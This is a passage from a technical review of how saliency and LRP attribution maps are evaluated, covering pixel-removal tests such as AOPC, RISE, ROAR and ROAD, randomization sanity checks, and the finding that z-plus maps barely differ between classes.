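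Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP to change a model's behaviour. They studied models that answer questions about pictures or sounds and sometimes "hallucinate", for example by describing an object that isn't there. Their method, LIME, adjusts the keys and values while the model generates its answer so that more relevance falls on the picture. On yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains an object, LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%. When the same model described pictures freely, the share of sentences that mentioned an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were present (72% instead of 75.2%).

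To find out whether relevance itself made the difference, Allouche and Keshet varied which tokens received more of it, using only questions about objects that were in the picture:

| Change to relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More on random tokens | 83.4% |
| More on the picture | 90.4% |
| More on the region with the object | 92.1% |
| Less on the picture | 82.7% |
| Less on the region with the object | 79.8% |

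The results fall in the order expected if relevance tracked the model's use of the picture, and in the random control, an arbitrary adjustment of similar form did not help. The correct answer to all these questions was "yes", so a general bias towards "yes" would also raise accuracy. Such a bias cannot fully explain the improvement, because LIME also improved accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects.

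The experiment is better evidence for total relevance over a large group of tokens than for the value of any single patch. Allouche and Keshet assume that LIME can only move relevance from one token to another, because LRP conserves the total. AttnLRP's softmax rule does not guarantee conservation, so the picture's share could also grow because relevance was lost elsewhere.

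## Does removing the highlighted pixels show that a map is faithful?

If a classifier's output depends on certain pixels, destroying those pixels should change the output more than destroying others. Removal tests measure this change as a proxy for faithfulness. Much of the evidence for LRP comes from these tests, including AttnLRP's large lead over gradient methods on vision transformers. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, so the output may change because of the replacement as well as the loss of the original.

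### Deleting pixels in order of relevance

In the pixel flipping test of 2015, Bach and colleagues removed the pixels of a handwritten digit by inverting them. Colour photographs have no such opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore generalised the test to region perturbation:

1. Compute a map for the class that the network predicts.
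2. Divide the picture into small squares and rank them from most to least relevant.
3. Fill the top square with random colours and record the class score. Go on to the next square, leaving the earlier ones filled.
4. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all pictures.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

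Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after *k* removals, *L* is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over pictures. A large area means the score fell early, which counts in the map's favour.

In the two-pixel network, suppose we remove a pixel by setting it to zero. Removing the first pixel and then the second takes the score from 7 to 2 to 0. The drops from the original score are 0, 5 and 7, so the area is (0 + 5 + 7)/3 = 4. Removing them in the opposite order takes the score from 7 to 8 to 0, so the area is (0 − 1 + 7)/3 = 2.

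All twelve maps in the earlier comparison table rank the first pixel above the second, so they all get an area of 4, even though the second pixel has a relevance of −1 under LRP-0 and +2 under z-plus. The area cannot reflect this disagreement because it depends only on the order of the pixels. A map of (1000, 999) would also get 4. The map from Montavon and colleagues' squared-weights rule, (2.3, 4.7), ranks the second pixel first and gets a lower score of 2.

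Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 photographs of objects from ImageNet and 5,040 photographs of scenes from each of SUN397 and MIT Places. They compared LRP with two older methods: sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient but not its sign, and deconvolution, which sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive part at each ReLU. They filled the 100 top-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each picture, with random colours, and repeated the test ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

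LRP had the largest area on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of alpha-beta. Deconvolution had the next largest. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order.

All five researchers had also co-written the original LRP paper, but they took some care to be fair by using other people's classifiers unchanged and keeping the LRP settings from the earlier paper. They also argue that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, because it does not involve conservation. That is true, but filling a square with random colours is a large change, while the gradient describes the effect of a slight one. Samek and colleagues themselves say that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". Their result is good evidence that LRP found regions whose destruction lowers the score, but it does not show that the gradient was wrong about slight changes.

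The area also depends on the classifier. When Samek and colleagues computed it at successive stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area tracked the network's accuracy. A larger area for one network than for another therefore does not mean that its maps are more faithful.

### What to put in place of a pixel

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores in *RISE*, called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least relevant and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. Insertion starts from an image without detail, restores the pixels in the same order and measures the area under the resulting probability curve, where higher is better.

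Deletion measures whether the network can still recognize the class without the top-ranked pixels, and insertion measures whether those pixels alone are enough. If an image shows two traffic lights and either one is enough for the network to recognize the class, a map that marks only one of them will score well on insertion and badly on deletion.

The two scores can rank the same methods very differently. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports both for ImageNet pictures. LRP with the epsilon rule tied for the best deletion score, 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method. On insertion, RISE had the best score, 0.50, and LRP had only 0.28.

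Petsiuk and colleagues did not find a neutral way to remove or restore pixels. They point out that restoring an oval region on a plain background can lead the classifier to detect a balloon, so they began insertion from a blurred copy of the picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a drop in the classifier's output is evidence for the map only if it happens because the classifier has lost evidence, and the output may also drop because the damaged picture looks like nothing in the training data.

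The replacement can also favour methods that use the same one. RISE makes its maps by dimming random parts of the picture to zero, running the classifier on each result, and averaging the masks with the class probabilities as weights. A deletion test that blanks out regions repeats much of this procedure. In the two-pixel network, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 2 (white), integrated gradients gave (8, −1) for a black reference and (0, 1) for a white one. The areas over the curve are:

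| Map | Removed pixels become black | Removed pixels become white |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 4 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, white reference | 2 | 0.67 |

Each map wins when the test uses its own reference.

### How consistent the rankings are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used statistics from psychological testing to measure how reliable removal scores are. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. The network had no bias terms, so they could use gradient times input in place of LRP's epsilon rule. The other methods were sensitivity analysis, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values using DeepLIFT. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which does not use the network.

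They removed up to 100 pixels from each picture, either most relevant first or least relevant first. In the second case, a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. The average results depended on the order and the replacement:

- *Most relevant first.* Gradient times input did best when the average colour of the collection replaced the pixels. DeepSHAP did best when random colours replaced them.
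- *Least relevant first.* The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst, with either replacement.

Deep Taylor decomposition is a form of LRP, so which version of LRP looked more faithful depended on the order of removal. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low relevance to large areas of one colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. A map can therefore score well by following the edges in the photograph.

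Averages over 10,000 pictures also hide large differences between pictures. Tomsett and colleagues measured the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the rankings of the methods disagree from picture to picture, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every picture, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. With random replacement colours and no edge detector, the most-relevant-first test scored only 0.13.

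Low consistency could mean that the scores are noise, or that one method might really be better for frogs and another for trucks. In either case, an average gives little help to someone judging a single map. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses the general problem with Meta-Rank, a benchmark covering several settings. Combining settings may make a ranking steadier, but it doesn't show which setting measures faithfulness.

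### Retraining on damaged pictures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to deal with the problem that damaged pictures are unfamiliar to the network. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, fills the gaps with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures. If the new network is much less accurate, the map gets a good score. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and three picture collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101. They trained five networks for every combination of method, collection and share of pixels removed.

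In a control experiment, Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

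The maps did surprisingly badly. These are accuracies on ImageNet after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, with lower values being better for the map:

| Pixels removed in order of | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 63.5% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% |

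SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The three basic methods mostly did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues say they did so at every level on every collection, but their full results contain exceptions at low levels. With 10% of the pixels removed on Birdsnap, for example, guided backpropagation gave 58.5% and random removal 60.1%. The study did not test LRP.

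Retraining solves one problem, but the new network is not the one that the maps describe. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution between pairs of classes, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow ranks the snow first, so ROAR removes the snow from the training pictures. The new network can then learn to recognise the animals instead. If it remains accurate, the faithful map gets a poor score.

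Hooker and colleagues' demonstration with artificial data has the same problem. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

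However, their formula adds noise from a common source to all 16 features. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the uninformative features, because subtracting them cancels noise in the four informative ones. The original model therefore depended on the uninformative features, and the test without retraining correctly showed a drop. Because of this dependence, the ranking that was the worst possible for the data was not the worst possible for the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

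### Information in the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object and ROAR removes it, but the new network can still tell the side from where the pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

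Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record only whether each pixel is missing. For one method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. They describe the leak with the identity

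$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The left side is what the damaged picture $x'$ reveals about the class *C*, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask *M* is known, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is the leak. The third would offset it, but vanishes if the holes are plain to see, as they are when one colour fills them all.

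To make the removed pixels harder to detect, they estimate each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for the four at the corners. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the estimates by their smoothness.

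This made the rankings much more consistent. Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, under different forms of the test. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | One fill colour | Estimated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
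| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the new test Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with over an hour for ROAR. It also tests the original network rather than a retrained one, so in principle it is a better test of faithfulness. But agreement between versions of a test is not enough to show that the test is right, because they may share a bias.

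ROAR and ROAD both appear to favor smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. They tested nine kinds of map, including random and edge-based ones, on three datasets at three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, gave no clear result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

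Blurring might help for a legitimate reason, since it can remove noise and leave a truer ranking of regions. It is harder to find a legitimate reason for the gap between two random baselines. When Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network, yet the rectangle looks like a far better map by this test, because a solid block can hide the object completely while scattered holes leave it recognisable. ROAR and ROAD therefore favour compact maps, which may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those two methods removed whole objects, whereas the others removed more scattered pixels.

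This matters for LRP because some of its rules produce smoother maps than others. Using the flat rule in the lower layers, for example, makes a map coarser, and that alone could raise its score. Lee and Millan Arias's comparison on vision transformers is less prone to this bias because they removed whole patches for every method. However, they used only one kind of replacement, so the comparison does not show whether LRP would still lead with a different one.

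### Predicting the size of the effect

A stricter definition of faithfulness appears in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own language model, Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions (such as masking words) and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

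- *Agreement.* The attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta}$ the change that the attribution implies, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
- *Validity.* The model's training included altered inputs of this kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement concerns amounts, so it can separate maps that get the same area over the curve. In the two-pixel network, suppose we predict the effect of removing pixels by adding up their relevance:

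| Map | Fall from removing first pixel | Second pixel | Both | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Observed* | 5 | −1 | 7 | – |
| LRP-0 | 8 | −1 | 7 | 3 |
| LRP z-plus | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| LRP gamma, γ = 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| LRP bounded pixels, range 0 to 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 5 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

These maps all have an area of 4, but their largest errors range from 1.5 to 4. LRP-0 overstates the effect of removing the first pixel alone, and z-plus has the wrong sign for the second. Occlusion is exact for single pixels but wrong for the pair. No map with one number per pixel can be exact for all three removals, because the two single effects add up to 4 and the joint effect is 7. Judged by largest error, the best possible map is (6, 0), which is off by 1 for each removal. Any claim that a map agrees with the removal effects therefore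 has to include the tolerance and the removals it covers.

Ordinary removal tests neglect the validity condition. Steerling-8B meets it for missing words because it was trained to restore randomly masked words, so a masked word is normal input. An image classifier could meet it by training on pictures with randomly masked patches. Unlike ROAR, this would test the same network that the maps explain. The network also couldn't learn the class from the positions of the masks during training, because no map would have chosen them.

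This does not help explain an existing classifier that was not trained on masks. It also does not settle which reference to use, since a network can be familiar with both black and white patches and respond differently to each. Madsen and colleagues also define a word's relevance as the change in the output when a mask replaces it. Agreement for single words therefore holds by definition, and only interventions on several words at once test the attribution.

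For an ordinary classifier, a good removal score shows that, on average and with the replacement used, destroying the top-ranked pixels lowers the output more than destroying randomly chosen ones. The evidence is stronger if this holds for several replacements and if the random baseline removes regions of the same shape. A good score does not show that the map has the right sign for a pixel's relevance or the right size for its effect, or that the map of any single picture is faithful. It also does not guarantee that the map depends on the network, since Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector was among the best on the least-relevant-first test without using the network.

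## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

In a randomization test, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. The output of an edge detector, for example, would be the same for any network.

### Replacing weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random ones and recomputed the map for the same picture. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. Their largest network, Inception v3, classified ImageNet photographs and took 17 steps to randomize. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

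To compare the maps before and after, they used several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM comes from image processing and compares two images patch by patch. For a patch of map *A* and the same patch of map *B*, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2\,m_A m_B}{k + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k' + 2\,s_{AB}}{k' + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a patch and $s^2$ its variance. The covariance $s_{AB}$ measures whether the two maps rise and fall at the same pixels, and $k$ and $k'$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0 because their covariance is zero. In a randomization test, a low score is the better result.

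The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both looked the same however much of the network was random, partly because of a bug in the 2018 code. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reported that the bug had kept these maps identical even after the early layers were random. The paper's own runs still confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layers, which decide between the classes.

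The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the picture. Black background pixels have a value of zero, so they get zero relevance whatever the gradient is, and a random gradient times a handwritten 3 still looks like a 3 with scrambled colours. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication, the maps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT responded to randomization.

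Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still put positive relevance on most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues add that an analyst could easily mistake the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients for explanations of a working classifier.

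Passing the test is weak evidence in a map's favor, since a program that drew random noise using the network's weights as a seed would pass perfectly. Failing seems more serious, and LRP did poorly. Adebayo and colleagues covered LRP only through its equivalence to gradient times input, but *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied LRP itself to VGG-16 and found that the structure of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

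### How the z-plus rule loses the class

Sixt and colleagues explained why this happens. The z-plus rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For a given picture, these shares form a matrix for each layer, with one column for each neuron in the layer above. No entry is negative and, biases aside, each column adds up to one. The relevance map is then a product:

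$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

$Z_1$ is the matrix next to the pixels, $Z_n$ is the one next to the output, and *v* is a list with the class score in the position of the class being explained and zeros elsewhere. Explaining a different class changes only *v*.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a product of more and more non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^\top$, where *c* and γ are fixed lists of numbers, and multiplying it by *v* gives

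$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The bracket is a single number, so changing the class can only scale the values in the map *c* or reverse their signs. The change in scale is invisible because software rescales maps for display.

For example, suppose every layer has the matrix with columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another class with all of it on the second. The cosine of the angle between the two results measures how well their directions agree:

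| Multiplications | First class | Second class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.35 |
| 3 | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.80 |
| 5 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.95 |
| 10 | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.999 |

After ten layers, the maps for the two classes are almost the same, although they started with nothing in common. Each layer multiplies by a matrix, which replaces the results with weighted averages of the matrix's columns. These averages lie between the columns, so the range of possible directions narrows with every layer. Sixt and colleagues picture this range as a shrinking cone.

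The two-pixel network shows the first stage of this narrowing. Under z-plus, $h_1$ passes all its relevance to the first pixel and $h_2$ splits its relevance equally, so the first pixel gets at least half of the relevance for any class with a positive score. Suppose we add a second class with the score $-h_1 + h_2$. For the picture (2, 1) this score is 3, and near that picture it equals $3x_2$, so slight changes to the first pixel do not change it. LRP-0 gives the map (0, 3), but z-plus gives (1.5, 1.5).

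Negative entries can undo the mixing. A matrix with columns (2, −1) and (3, −2) also conserves relevance, because each column adds up to one, but applying it twice restores the original vector. After ten multiplications, the two classes would still be at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Not every matrix with negative entries does this, but without negative entries the cone cannot widen again.

The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet the second requirement easily. In a convolutional layer, neurons that cover distant parts of the picture share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles, and the directions align within small areas before they align across the whole map. A real network also has a limited number of layers. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the directions to align,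 but we have to measure how closely they have aligned by the time relevance reaches the pixels.

### One map for every class

Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images for each. They first compared the map for a picture's true class with the map for a class chosen at random. For z-plus and similar methods, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

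Randomizing the weights from the top down split the methods into the same two groups. The z-plus map sometimes flipped its sign when the last layer became random, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and kept the higher similarity.

In another experiment, Sixt and colleagues randomized the relevance instead of the network. They placed two unrelated random vectors at an upper layer, propagated both down, and measured the cosine between them at each layer. They repeated this with five random vectors for each picture. Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules, including guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The median cosine for z-plus was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so depth was not the only cause.

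LRP-0 and DeepLIFT were the exceptions. LRP-0 follows the gradient, whose matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but each can turn into the other as relevance passes back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT's vectors aligned as well. The alpha-beta rule also uses negative contributions, but its vectors still aligned with the common setting of α = 2 and β = −1. With α = 5 and β = −4, they aligned less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Settings large enough to prevent the alignment made the maps noisy.

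If the maps ignore the class, it is odd that users did not notice in five years. Sixt and colleagues suggest that users tended to blame the network when a map looked wrong, and that the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture. A map that highlights the only object looks right for the correct class, and few users ask for the map of a wrong class. Sixt and colleagues concede that the defect may not matter for some tasks, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where small local features may predict the diagnosis and the picture contains little conflicting evidence.

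### Mixed rules and contrastive LRP

Other researchers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity before 2020 and had proposed remedies. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested one that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the upper layers of VGG-16 did change this method's maps, but mainly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer. The fine detail within each area stayed the same. LRP-0 can send more relevance towards the cat than the dog, but the alpha-beta layers then determine which details are highlighted, and those details are the same for every class.

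The combination helped less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Below that layer, an averaging step passes the same relevance to every position. The last convolutional grid is only 7 by 7, so a few more layers are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP in 2018. It computes one z-plus map for the class of interest and another for all the other classes together, scales each map to sum to one, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part:

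$$R = \max\big(0,\ n(R_{\text{class}}) - n(R_{\text{others}})\big)$$

Here *n* is the scaling. In the ten-layer example, subtracting the second class's map from the first's gives about (0.03, −0.03), so contrastive LRP highlights the first neuron for the first class and the second neuron for the second class. This restores a distinction between the classes, but the difference it shows is small. After twenty layers the difference would be less than 0.001, and rescaling would make it look just as bright. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not solve the underlying problem. They say the same of contrastive excitation backpropagation, which adds negative weights in the final layer only.

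### The reply from LRP's authors

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using randomization tests to rank or reject methods. Most of them had also written the original LRP paper. They accepted that a map should respond to changes in the network's weights, but argued that a method can do badly on the test for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights.

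Two kinds of test gave conflicting results. In the first, run on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), the 30 regions with the highest relevance in each of 1,000 pictures were replaced by blurred copies. The predicted probability fell much faster when guided backpropagation or several LRP variants chose the regions than when the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. On the second, the randomization test, guided backpropagation and the same LRP variants did worse than the gradient methods.

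Binder and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to noise. They prove that, among maps whose expected covariance is not negative, pure noise has the lowest expected SSIM. Suppose a map consists of a pattern with a variance of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 3, and randomizing the network changes the noise but not the pattern. The maps before and after have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 each, so their SSIM is 2/8 = 0.25, assuming equal means and negligible constants. Without the noise it would be 1. The pattern is equally insensitive to the network in both cases, but the noisy map appears to pass the randomization test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the test favours every method based on them.

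Binder and colleagues also argue that parts of a map should stay the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should give that pixel no relevance in both cases. They randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and made LRP maps with a mixture of the bounded-pixel rule, gamma and LRP-0. The surface of a lake and a stretch of grass had little relevance before and after randomization, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out in both cases.

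Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. If one activation is five times as large as another and both have random weights from the same zero-centred normal distribution, the smaller one contributes more only about 13% of the time. The regions that most strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the output of a partly random network too.

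Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past one or more layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little. This argument does not apply to the standard procedure, which randomizes the output layer first. There is then no reason to expect the new class scores to resemble the old ones, even if the same activations still reach the output layer.

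Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but that the size of the effect should not be used to rank methods. They also question the test's practical relevance, because nobody deploys a classifier with random upper layers.

### What the reply leaves standing

The reply shows that a high SSIM after randomization does not prove a map unfaithful, because some similarity is legitimate and a noisy method can get a low SSIM without being more faithful. The reply also weakens the comparison with the gradient methods, whose SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 between classes may be partly due to noise.

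The objections to the randomization test do not fully explain the near-identical maps for different classes. That experiment used the trained network with all its weights intact, so the objection that a partly random network is implausible does not apply. Noise lowers the SSIM, so it can't explain values close to 1. Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers does apply, since both classes rely on the same lower layers. It justifies leaving the same lake blank in both maps, but not giving the same relevance to everything else, for instance when a photograph shows a cat and a dog and the user asks about each in turn. The objections also do not affect the theorem or the experiment with random relevance vectors, as neither depends on SSIM or on randomized weights.

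LRP's good results on occlusion tests don't rule out this defect. The maps in these tests are usually made for the predicted class, in pictures with one main object. A map that marks the most striking object regardless of class will then mark the right region, and covering that region will lower the network's score for the predicted class.

How much this matters for LRP depends on the rule. Maps made with z-plus in every layer, as deep Taylor decomposition prescribes for ready-made networks, show very little about why the network scored one class above another. LRP-0 avoids this problem, but its maps are noisy, like the gradient's. The usual combinations of rules fall in between. On a network like VGG-16, they can show roughly where the evidence for a class is, but the fine detail is not specific to that class.

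Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer another explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomization. They prove that the alpha-beta rule's values stay within limits that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. For example, doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles the corresponding gradients but does not change the shares in which the rule divides relevance. This helps explain why LRP's values stay stable, but it explains less about the randomization test's results, because the test usually rescales the maps before comparing them. It also does not address class-insensitivity.

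### Revised tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the data. If a photograph contains a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures that combined several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. However, two separately trained networks also differ in their lower layers, so a method that ignored the upper layers could still produce different maps for them. Passing this version therefore does not rule out the defect that Sixt and colleagues found. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining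 Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and the results varied with the detector.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the randomization test. Two of the four researchers had also worked on Binder and colleagues' reply. Their Smooth test averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture before the comparison. In the example with a noise variance of 3, averaging 50 independent copies would reduce that variance to 0.06 and raise the SSIM from 0.25 to 0.94, correctly showing that the pattern never changed. They also randomized the network from the bottom up, so that intact lower layers could not keep feeding the same features to the random ones above.

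As expected, the gradient methods did worse on the Smooth test than on the unsmoothed one, while z-plus and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between the methods' scores, much less than one might expect from Binder and colleagues' argument.

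*Measuring disorder.* Hedström and colleagues' Efficient test does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and asks whether the map has become more disordered. To measure disorder, it sorts the relevance values into bins and computes the entropy ξ from the share $p_i$ of values in each bin:

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

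If the trained network's map has 75% of its values in one bin and 25% in another, its entropy is 0.56. If the random network's map has half in each, its entropy is 0.69 and the score is 0.23. A positive score counts in the method's favour. Hedström and colleagues applied the test to ten methods on two ImageNet networks and on small networks for digits and clothing. No method was consistently best, and none reached the disorder expected of a completely random map.

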